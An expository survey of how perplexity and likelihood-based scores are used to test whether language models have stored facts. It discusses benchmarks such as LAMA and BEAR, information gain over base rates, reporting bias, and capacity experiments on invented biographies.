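# Perplexity as a measure of factual knowledge in language models: what entity frequency, style and tokenisation do to it

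## What perplexity is and how it is used to measure knowledge

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of writing, to give a probability to each possible next piece of a passage. The higher the probabilities the model gives to the text that actually follows, the lower the perplexity. Engineers have used perplexity to compare models since the 1970s.

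Since about 2019, researchers have also used perplexity, and scores built from the same probabilities, to test whether a model has learned a particular fact. A model that has learned that Kampala is the capital of Uganda should give the sentence "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" a higher probability than a model that has not. But other factors also affect that probability, such as how common the words are, how the sentence is phrased, and how the tokeniser splits "Kampala" into pieces. The probability is therefore good evidence of stored knowledge (information about a particular fact held in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) only when researchers control for these other factors.

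### From tokens to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. The tokeniser, a fixed procedure with a set vocabulary, cuts the text into tokens. The model then assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. The product becomes tiny as the text gets longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the log-likelihood, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the model predicted the text better.

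Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among ten tokens.

In the sentence "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the answer span, meaning the words that carry the fact under test, is "Kampala". Suppose the tokeniser splits it into "Kam" and "pala", and the model assigns "Kam" a probability of 0.30 after "The capital of Uganda is" and "pala" a probability of 0.95 after "Kam" (both numbers are made up). The probability of the span is then 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, and its log-likelihood is −1.204 − 0.051 = −1.255 nats. The mean negative log-probability over the two tokens is 0.63 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.87.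 Nearly all the uncertainty is in "Kam", since little else could follow it here, but the average weights both tokens equally.

### Whole text, answer span, ranking

People use "perplexity" for several quantities that behave quite differently. The standard one covers a whole text. Suppose a model gives the first five words of the Uganda sentence probabilities of 0.05, 0.002, 0.9, 0.005 and 0.4. The surprisal of all seven tokens then totals 16.8 nats, which gives the sentence a perplexity of 11.0. The answer, "Kampala", accounts for about 7% of that total. If another model gives "Kampala" a tenth of the probability, the sentence's perplexity rises to 15.3. The increase is the same if the other model leaves the probability of "Kampala" unchanged and gives "capital" a tenth of the probability instead, so whole-text perplexity cannot distinguish these two models.

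One remedy is to check which words the difference comes from. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in only a few pivotal words, and measures how much of the gap in perplexity comes from those words and how much from the rest. For long texts, the score also depends on how much context each token gets, because a model can take in only so many tokens at once. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that the same GPT-2 model scores 19.44 on a text split into separate blocks and 16.44 on the same text when the blocks overlap.

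Perplexity over the answer span scores only the answer's tokens and uses the rest of the sentence as context. In the example, it rises from 1.87 to 5.92 when Kampala becomes ten times less likely, and does not change when the same happens only to "capital". This is much closer to what a researcher wants to know, but it does not settle what counts as a low perplexity. The model gives Kampala a fairly high probability of 0.285, but it gives 0.40 to Entebbe, the seat of government in colonial times.

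A ranking score deals with this by checking whether the correct answer is more probable than each of the listed wrong answers. Its absolute probability no longer matters, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.001 passes if every wrong answer listed is less probable. However, the result depends heavily on which wrong answers are listed. The model in the last paragraph fails if Entebbe is among them, but may well pass if they are Thimphu and Buenos Aires.

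### From LAMA to BEAR

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced LAMA, the test that most later work builds on or disputes. It starts from facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. For most relations they wrote a template by hand and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". By their definition, a model knows the fact if it predicts the missing word. They mainly tested BERT, a masked language model, which learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, whereas causal models such as the GPT family predict from left to right. Every model ranked the right word against the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

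On the largest collection, with 41 relations from Wikidata, the large version of BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, averaged over relations. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the relation's most frequent answer scored 22.0%. Petroni and colleagues argued that one hand-written template gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better wording might have brought out the fact. But this argument doesn't account for correct answers that were presumably guesses, and the 22% baseline suggests there could be many. LAMA also admitted only single-token answers, which excluded many long and rare names.

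*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports more serious problems in LAMA's data. In the relation that links places to continents, the right answer was Antarctica in 72% of cases, because Wikidata has entries for many small polar islands. For "Germany shares a border with", LAMA listed Poland as the answer and scored Denmark as wrong, though both are correct. Some subjects' names contained the answer, as in the question of who makes the Apple Watch. LAMA also has gaps in the middle of sentences, which causal models cannot fill.

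Their replacement scores complete statements:

1. For each fact, insert the subject and every candidate answer into the template, giving one full sentence per candidate.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each sentence by summing over its tokens. For masked models, hide the tokens one at a time and add up the results, a substitute known as the pseudo-log-likelihood.
3. Take the candidate with the highest total as the model's answer. The BEAR score is the share of facts for which this is the true one.

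In their illustration, the sentence about Uganda scores −6.2 with Kampala, −7.1 with Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 with Thimphu and −9.8 with Buenos Aires, so the model passes. The words before the answer are the same in all four sentences, so their scores cancel out. For a causal model and a template that ends with the answer, ranking statements therefore gives the same order as ranking answer spans by log-likelihood. Wiland and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens instead of summing, which tended to do worse. They suggest that the nearly certain later pieces of a long word, like "pala", pull its average up.

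The dataset has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, and each fact has a single correct answer. Within a relation, each answer is correct equally often, so always picking the same one does no better than random guessing, which scores 4.7% overall. Wiland and colleagues dropped subjects whose names overlap with the answer and relations likely to change over time, such as where a person lives. Scores in 2024 ranged from 11.4% for a small multilingual model to 66.9% for Meta's Llama-2-13b.

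This is a far better test than LAMA, and guessing scores much lower on it. Balancing the answers controls how often each one is correct, but not how readily a model produces "Buenos Aires" regardless of the question. A model with a strong bias towards an answer can still fail on a fact it has stored or get credit for one it has not.

### Why researchers use likelihood

The most obvious reason to measure knowledge with perplexity is that it takes less work than generating answers. Scoring a sentence takes one pass through a causal model, whereas generating an answer takes a pass for every token, and a person or another model must then judge the result. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) ran the larger, 40,916-fact version of BEAR on 42 successive checkpoints of a model in training in about a day on one graphics processor. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves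 and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes that a common evaluation package scores hundreds of benchmarks by log-likelihood.

Likelihood can also measure knowledge in models that cannot yet hold a conversation. A model that has only been pretrained may follow a question with three more questions, as a quiz page would. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model reliably writes when prompted from what an algorithm can extract from its probabilities. Reading the probabilities does not require the model to follow instructions, and they do not depend on the rule that picks the next token during generation. Sampling is a poor substitute for reading them directly, because an answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand attempts.

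Likelihood is also graded. A small model may get nearly every question wrong while the probability it gives to the right answers rises from 0.001 to 0.01, an improvement that right-or-wrong marking would not show. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured the benefit by replacing each benchmark's usual mark with the likelihood of the correct answer per byte of text. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the ratio of real differences between models to random variation during training rose from 27.9 to 61.8. The ranking of models with 150 million parameters then predicted the ranking of models with a billion parameters in 85.3% of cases, up from 68.3%. On SQuAD, another question-answering set, the share of cases predicted correctly rose only from 59.7% to 61.7%. These results concern only how steady a ranking is, and a steady score can still measure something other than knowledge.

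Developers still use likelihood scores to make training decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures of text, scoring each model by the likelihood it gave to correct answers, and using the results to choose the mixture for a six-trillion-token training run. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) applied BEAR to recent models and used the candidate answers' scores to calculate each model's confidence in its top answer. Most models were overconfident. Averaging over five wordings of each statement greatly reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. For a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the typical gap fell from 11.4 percentage points to 3.4.

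### What "knowing a fact" can mean

Suppose a model ranks Kampala first among possible answers for the capital of Uganda. Whether it knows the capital depends on how we define knowledge, and definitions range from loose to very strict.

The least demanding sense of knowledge is preferring the true answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions of knowledge. It treats a model's belief as high confidence relative to the alternatives, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. Ranking scores roughly measure this relative confidence.

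Writing the true answer is harder for a model than preferring it to a wrong one. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model on places in small cities before training it on them. The model gave the true answer a higher average log-probability per token than a wrong one in 71% of pairs, where chance is 50%. But it wrote the true answer in only 8.1% of cases, when about 6.7% would be expected from guessing. Reporting only the preference would therefore suggest that the model had some knowledge of these cities, even though its written answers suggest next to none.

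By a stricter standard, a model knows a fact only if it still gives the right answer when the prompt is reworded. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but, as Fierro and colleagues point out, complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Changing the type of question is a harder test. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of two Olmo models, testing each by sentence completion, open question, multiple choice, true-or-false verification and two other formats. If a model stores each fact in one place, a fact it can retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it has mastered. In the smaller model, this prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it. The exact rate depends on the threshold for counting a fact as retrieved,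 but it stayed near half for that model at all three thresholds they tried. A likelihood score on a completion sentence is therefore mainly evidence that the model can supply the fact in a completion, and more support is needed to conclude that it knows the fact in general.

In the most demanding sense, knowing a fact means being able to use it in inference. By this standard, a model that can't infer that Lionel Messi lives in Miami may not know that he plays for Inter Miami. A model can also infer a correct answer without having stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) sorts facts by whether the model has encoded them and whether it can recall them, with and without reasoning first. One category is facts that the model seems not to have encoded but gets right after reasoning, perhaps by combining other facts or making an educated guess.

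### Which two things a study compares

A perplexity means little alone, so nearly every claim about knowledge rests on a comparison. What can go wrong depends on which one.

Some studies compare one model's perplexity on two facts, such as the capitals of Uganda and Bhutan. The tokeniser, the training text and the model's general command of English are the same for both, but Kampala and Thimphu differ in how often they appear in print and in how many tokens they take up. Either difference can make one answer look better known.

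When one fact is compared in two models, the words are the same but nearly everything else can differ. The models may split "Kampala" differently, so their per-token averages cover different units. *Byte Language Models* (2026) follows common practice and divides by the number of bytes instead, though *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) argues that even this figure depends on the tokeniser. Models also differ in how confident they are. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. If confidence rises, accuracy must rise enough to offset it. One true answer at a probability of 0.001 adds about as many nats to the total loss as ten at 0.5, so a model that is right more often can still have worse perplexity because of a few confident mistakes.

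The remaining option is to follow one fact through the training of one model, as *From Data to Knowledge* and Elhelo and colleagues do. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because the wording and tokeniser stay fixed, but the model is also learning other things at the same time. Early in training, "Kampala" becomes more probable after "The capital of Uganda is" because the model has learned that a city's name belongs there. Scoring "Thimphu" in the same sentence at the same points in training gives a first check, since a gain that both names share does not come from learning about Uganda.

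## Theory: what the probability of a sentence contains besides the fact

Katz suggests testing factual knowledge with a ranking score: if "Paris" has a lower surprisal (negative log-probability) than "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is", the model has presumably encoded the fact. The argument behind this test, and behind most uses of perplexity to measure knowledge, runs roughly as follows:

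1. Training lowers a model's loss, meaning its average surprisal, on text.
2. Patterns that hold for many subjects can make an answer only so predictable. Once the model has used them up, the answer can become more predictable only through information about its own subject.
3. So a low surprisal on the answer shows that the model has stored information about that subject.

Training lowers loss on text by construction, but Veličković and colleagues proved that lower loss doesn't guarantee more right answers. What people write is also not always true. The claim about general patterns is nearly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because an answer can have low surprisal just by being common.

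### Where general patterns run out

The clearest evidence about general patterns comes from small models trained on invented biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). The paper adapts a dataset from Allen-Zhu and Li, who used losses of this kind to bound how many bits of knowledge a model stores. Each fictional person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The name and the type of attribute always come before the value, so predicting "Shanghai" after "James Frida Zhu is a native of" tests recall.

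A model that has learned nothing about individuals can still learn how common each birthplace is. Its lowest possible loss is then the entropy of the birthplace distribution, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline. With 200 equally common birthplaces, the baseline would be ln 200, or 5.3 nats. Their models reached the baseline quickly, stayed there for a long time, and fell below it only as they learned which value belonged to which person. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

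Any average loss below this baseline must come from information about individuals. In Zucchet and colleagues' artificial world, that information is knowledge, because no attribute could be worked out from another and remembering a sentence word for word did not help. They tested the model on each person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person.

In real text, stored knowledge is only one possible reason why the subject of a sentence makes an answer more predictable. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, give the example of the actor Jean Marais. A model can guess that his native language was French because his name looks French. Someone who had never heard of Marais could make the same guess.

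### Information gain

The no-knowledge baseline also shows how to repair the conclusion. What matters is how much more probable the answer becomes once the model sees the subject. For a subject $s$, a relation $r$ (such as "capital of") and an answer $a$, the surprisal splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p(a \mid s, r) \;=\; -\ln p(a \mid r) \;-\; \ln \frac{p(a \mid s, r)}{p(a \mid r)}$$

The base rate $p(a \mid r)$ is the probability the model gives the answer without seeing which subject the question is about, and general patterns determine it. The last term, the information gain (or pointwise mutual information), is the only part that depends on the subject. The first two steps of the argument therefore support a claim about information gain, and they support a claim about surprisal only when base rates are equal. If a model's base rates match the real frequencies of the answers, its average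 gain equals the difference between the no-knowledge baseline and its loss.

Raw likelihood and information gain can put two facts in opposite orders, as these made-up numbers show:

| Answer | Probability given the country | Base rate | Surprisal (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| Thimphu | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Paris, in a better-informed model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

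In the first two rows, naming Bhutan makes Thimphu 500 times more probable, while naming France barely raises the probability of Paris, which is already 0.08 with no country named. Raw likelihood still makes the capital of France look better known than the capital of Bhutan, because Paris has the lower surprisal.

The last row shows why gain can't replace probability. Since no probability exceeds 1, the gain can't exceed the surprisal at the base rate, which for Paris is 2.5 nats. A model that is 90% sure of Paris gains less than half as much as one that is 5% sure of Thimphu. Gain measures how much the subject contributed, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model would get the answer right still has to look at the probability. Gain can even be negative for a correct prediction. If the base rate of Paris were 0.60 and "France" lowered its probability to 0.55, Paris would still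 be the most likely answer. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) makes the same point about a closely related measure, which compares a model trained with the input to one trained without it.

The result also depends on how the researcher estimates the base rate. The researcher can use a prompt with no subject, such as "The capital of the country is", or average the answer's probability over many subjects. With 200 countries weighted equally, the 0.05 that Thimphu receives for Bhutan alone makes its base rate at least 0.00025, so the gain can't exceed 5.3 nats. The base rate of 0.0001 in the table would fit an average that weights countries by how often people write about them, with Bhutan's weight at 1 in 500.

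Dong and colleagues' score, KaRR, is the geometric mean of two ratios. The first divides the answer's probability by its base rate, which they calculate by averaging over subjects. This ratio is the exponential of the information gain. The second divides the answer's probability by its probability when the model sees the subject but not the relation. For example, "playwright" should be more probable after "Shakespeare works as a" than after Shakespeare's name and an arbitrary relation, such as "married a". Both ratios add up the probabilities of different names for the same thing.

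To test KaRR, its developers took real facts and replaced the right answer with a wrong one that GPT2-XL favours whatever the subject. A test that looked for the answer among the model's ten most likely outputs counted 64.3% of these false facts as known, while KaRR counted 1.9%. The comparison is fair because the reported differences imply that both methods accepted about 17% of the real facts. Averaging the raw probability over many prompts and requiring at least 0.13 accepted none of the false facts, but only 7.5% of the real ones. A strict threshold on raw probability therefore also avoids counting favoured answers as knowledge, but it misses more of what the model knows. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar correction, called domain conditional pointwise mutual information, to multiple-choice options.

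### The same problem in grammar

Linguists have argued for decades about whether probability can reveal grammatical knowledge. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but it was very improbable when he wrote it in 1957. Some critics of language models argue that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, a probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why there need not be one.

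They treat a sentence as the result of someone wanting to convey a message and then putting it into words, with or without a mistake. The probability of a string of words $\mathbf{s}$ is then a sum over every message $m$ that could lie behind it, and over whether the speaker realised the message grammatically ($g = 1$) or not ($g = 0$):

$$P(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(\mathbf{s} \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

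Here $P(m)$ is how likely anyone is to express the message at all. To simplify the sum, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, that mistakes are rare, with a probability of about $\epsilon$, and that a mistake usually leaves the sentence close to what the speaker intended. The probability of a grammatical sentence then comes almost entirely from its own message $m^*$, and that of an ungrammatical sentence one mistake away comes from the same message plus the cost of the mistake:

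$$\ln P(\text{grammatical}) \approx \ln P(m^*) \qquad \ln P(\text{ungrammatical}) \approx \ln P(m^*) + \ln \epsilon + c$$

The constant $c$ depends on how many different mistakes are possible and on how common the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the message term and leaves the mistake term, but only if the two sentences share a message. "He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", since people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

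Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language:

1. Within a minimal pair, the log-probabilities of the two sentences should rise and fall together, and less closely as their meanings move apart. The results largely confirmed both parts.
2. The gap in log-probability within a pair should follow the gap in people's ratings of how acceptable the sentences sound, again less closely as the meanings move apart. The gaps did correlate in both languages. The weakening with distance appeared in English but not clearly in Chinese.
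3. When all the sentences go into one pool, probability may separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical poorly. In the English data, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one (a measure called AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) never exceeded 0.75. This was true of all five scores they tried, including ones that correct for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time.

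The prediction about pooled sentences matters most for measuring knowledge, but it is also the weakest of the three. How well probability separates the pooled sentences depends on how much their messages vary, which the theory doesn't specify in advance, so many results would have been compatible with it. Pairing also helped only modestly with the best of the scores, since an AUC of 0.75 is not far below 80%. The correlations within pairs are better evidence that messages and mistakes both contribute to probability as the equation describes.

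### From grammar to facts

Hu and colleagues apply their framework only to grammar, so applying it to facts is an extension, and it requires more than replacing grammaticality with truth. "The moon emerge" is a faulty wording of a message that also has a correct wording, whereas "The capital of Uganda is Entebbe" expresses a different message from the sentence about Kampala, one that people may be more or less likely to express. Because a true sentence and a false one never share a message, $P(m)$ can't cancel completely.

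Part of it can. For a sentence that ends with the answer, the log-probability is a sum of three terms:

$$\ln P(\text{sentence}) = \ln P(\text{words before the answer}) + \ln p(a \mid r) + \text{information gain}$$

The first term is how likely anyone is to raise this topic in these words. It varies enormously, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A true statement about a small river in Bhutan can score far below a false one about Paris because few people write about the river. A single threshold on a sentence's probability mixes all three terms. When a researcher ranks answers to the same question, as in BEAR, the first term cancels, so matched pairs can be informative even when a threshold is not.

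The closest test of this idea is by Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, who kept the whole claim fixed and changed what came before it. They scored each claim once after a prompt such as "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same prompt with "false". By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true are

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

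and the two scores serve as estimates of the two probabilities of the claim. Anything that changes both scores by the same proportion cancels, such as a rare name or an awkward phrase.

They tested this on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ranking the statements by perplexity alone gave an AUC of 0.72 in English and 0.64 on average. The contrast between the two prompts raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.69, about as good as asking the models directly whether each statement was true. The likelihood after the "true" prompts alone reached only 0.63 on average, so the improvement came from the subtraction, not the prompt. In Hindi, the contrast raised the AUC only from 0.56 to 0.58.

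So the contrast improves on a threshold, but by less than the theory might suggest. Perplexity alone also did much better than chance in English. One likely reason is that the statements are all short and cover only six topics, which holds much of the first term steady. A threshold would probably do worse on more varied text.

### Likely to be said, and true

A model trained on text learns how likely people are to write a sentence, and the sentence's truth matters only as far as it affects what people write. Even a perfectly trained model should therefore give some true sentences a low probability, because people have little reason to write them. Researchers call this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that people seldom write that grass is green, and that news reports mention plane crashes far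 more than motorcycle crashes, which may well be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) says more generally that likely events appear too rarely in text and unlikely ones too often. However, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone.

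A good theory of what people choose to say might let researchers correct for this. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proposes one based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. In this theory, speakers say what they believe, which may be false, and favour sentences that tell the listener a lot and take little effort to say. They avoid redundancy, so after "I have two cats" they would hardly ever add "I have a cat". A true sentence that follows from what came before should therefore have an especially low probability.

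Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this with real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* and mostly found the opposite effect. On the broad datasets, sentences that followed logically from the previous one were more probable than the theory allowed, and the proposed test for them worked best with its sign reversed. This seems to be because people repeat themselves. In six collections of text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, whereas the theory allows for fewer than one in 10,000. Since the theory was mostly wrong about even the direction of the effect, researchers can't rely on it to calculate how likely people are to state a given truth.

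Conversely, if most of the text about a subject contains the same mistake, the model with the lowest loss gives that mistake the highest probability. The result is less obvious when the truth and the mistake are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

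When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the correct solutions received 59.0% in the largest model, which has 86 million parameters, but smaller models did not favour them. One false rule of a different design did receive less probability than the truth, about 44% in the 86-million-parameter model, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain. These are small models doing mathematics, so the percentages may not carry over to large models and facts about the world. But the experiment does isolate the first step of the argument, and it suggests that lowering loss on text does little to make a model favour truth over a consistent mistake.

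A language model has one indirect reason to track truth, which is that false statements cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a collection of news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the next statement better. The paper also calculates how much this could help in a simplified setting where each text makes two statements, either both true or both chosen at random. Knowing which kind of text it is lowers the loss on the second statement by up to 0.69 nats when half the texts are true, but by only 0.06 when 99% are.

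In this world, however, the "true" answer is only the one that appears most often with its subject, so a model could learn to track consensus in the same way. The mechanism can also lower the probability of a true answer. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a good text predictor should assign a high probability to another false claim. A true answer may then have high surprisal even though the model has stored the fact.

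### What comparison under the same context removes

Comparing the true answer only with false answers to the same question, after exactly the same words, removes the effects of the topic, the phrasing and any earlier falsehoods, because these are the same for every answer. It leaves three other influences in place.

The more wrong answers there are, the more probability they can have in total, even when each is less likely than the correct one. Suppose that half of all texts give Canberra as the capital of Australia, a quarter give Sydney and a quarter give Melbourne. A model that copies these frequencies passes every paired test, because it prefers Canberra to either alternative, but it puts half of its probability on wrong answers. Krestnikov found a large effect of this kind. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution to the error in its training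 text in 87.4% of pairs, but gave it only 59.0% of the probability when the comparison included every error that could have occurred. Reporting the correct answer's share of the total probability is therefore safer than reporting how often the model prefers it in pairs.

The answers' base rates also remain, since a model may rate Paris as more likely than Berlin for every country. To remove them, a researcher can change the subject as well, measuring how much more likely the model rates Kampala than Thimphu when the question is about Uganda, then subtracting the same measure when the question is about Bhutan. Each answer's base rate is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

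Changing the subject does not remove the effect of association, because some wrong answers are associated with one subject and not with another. This effect can be strong. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on pairs of sentences that had the same beginning but ended differently, one with a possible ending and the other with an impossible one. The models usually did well when the possible ending was also the typical one. But when the impossible ending was related to the context and the possible one was unusual and unrelated, every model scored at or below chance. For example, after "The car was given a parking ticket by the", the models tended to assign a higher probability to "brake" than to "explorer".

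Larger models were no better at this. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model chose correctly in all 154 pairs like "doctor" and "stamp" as the discoverer of a cure. In pairs like "guest" and "medication", where the impossible ending is the one related to the rest of the sentence, it chose the possible ending only 29% of the time. Michaelov and colleagues tested a general understanding of what people and objects can do, not facts about particular subjects. But the same kind of association between Entebbe and Uganda raises the probability of Entebbe in a sentence about Uganda and not in one about Bhutan, so it looks just like information about the capital.

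## Training experiments: facts planted in or removed from the training text

With an ordinary language model, nobody knows exactly which facts the training text contained, how often, or in what words. Some researchers get around this by planting invented facts in the text. Others delete real facts and train the model again. Either way, they know what the model had a chance to learn and can check whether the probability it assigns to an answer depends on that.

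### From loss to stored bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used only a model's loss to calculate how much knowledge it holds. They trained models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, a dataset that Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. Each biography covers the six attributes in random order, one per sentence, and each sentence uses one of 50 templates. One template begins "She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at" and ends with the name of a university.

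Average loss over all the words would be a poor measure here, because even a model that predicted every attribute value perfectly would still incur loss on the order of the attributes and the choice of templates. If all the choices are equally likely, this loss is about 30 nats per biography, almost as much as the 33 nats needed to specify the person's attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore count only the loss on the tokens of names and attribute values. They sum these losses instead of averaging them, so the result is the surprisal of the whole value, however many tokens it has.

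To see how a loss becomes a number of stored bits, imagine sending the full table of people and attributes to someone who has a copy of the model. If the model gives the right value a probability of $p$, an efficient code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send it. Without the model, a value costs as much as the no-knowledge baseline, which for one of 300 equally likely universities is $\log_2 300$, or 8.2 bits. Any saving must come from information in the model's parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for data of this kind. Leaving out small terms, the parameters must be able to hold at least

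$$N \log_2 \frac{N_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{name}}}} + N \log_2 \frac{S_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{value}}}} \ \text{bits}$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of values, one of which takes 47.6 bits to specify. The two $\ell$ terms are the average losses per person, in nats, on the name and on all the values together.

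Suppose a model with 20 million parameters has trained on a million people, and its losses are 14.4 nats on the name and 12 nats on the values (both made up):

1. Picking one of 160 million names takes 27.3 bits. The loss of 14.4 nats is 20.8 bits, so the model supplies 6.5 bits. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 13.8 nats here, since it can't know which of the million people comes next.
2. The values take 47.6 bits. The loss of 12 nats is 17.3 bits, so the model supplies 30.3 bits.
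3. The total is 36.8 bits per person, or 36.8 million bits for everyone. Dividing by 20 million parameters gives 1.84 bits per parameter.

The second step gives the average information gain in bits, because the base rates of these values are known and equal. The result is a lower bound on the information in the parameters, which also hold other things, such as the templates. The calculation also requires knowing the probability with which the researchers drew each value. Nobody knows these probabilities for the capitals of real countries, so the calculation doesn't work for real facts.

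### How much knowledge fits

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models with more capacity than the facts required learned nearly all of them. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered the maximum to 0.7 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, the maximum without rounding was about 1 bit per parameter.

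These numbers come from losses, so Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether the models could answer questions about the facts they had stored. They trained each model further on questions such as "What is Anya's birthday?" for half of the people and tested it on the other half. The models could do this for most of the stored facts. In the worst case, a model at the very limit of its capacity, total accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2.

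Models that had seen only one fixed biography of each person, repeated 1,000 times, had losses that implied almost the same capacity, close to 2 bits per parameter. But in earlier experiments Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models trained on such text could answer almost no questions about people who weren't included in the question training. So a low loss on the answer span can be good evidence that the information is in the parameters, but it doesn't show that the model can use it outside the original sentence. A researcher who measures perplexity only in the training wording can't distinguish these models from ones that can answer such questions.

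The surrounding text also matters a great deal. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored about 20 times less of them than it did without the junk. Even when the facts appeared 1,000 times, it stored 1.3 times less than a model that had seen them 100 times with no junk. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Starting each useful biography with a special token, much as a web page might start with "wikipedia.org", reduced the 20-fold loss to a 2-fold one. The model was not told what the token meant, so it must have learned during training to store the text that followed it. The number of times a fact appears is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether the model learned it.

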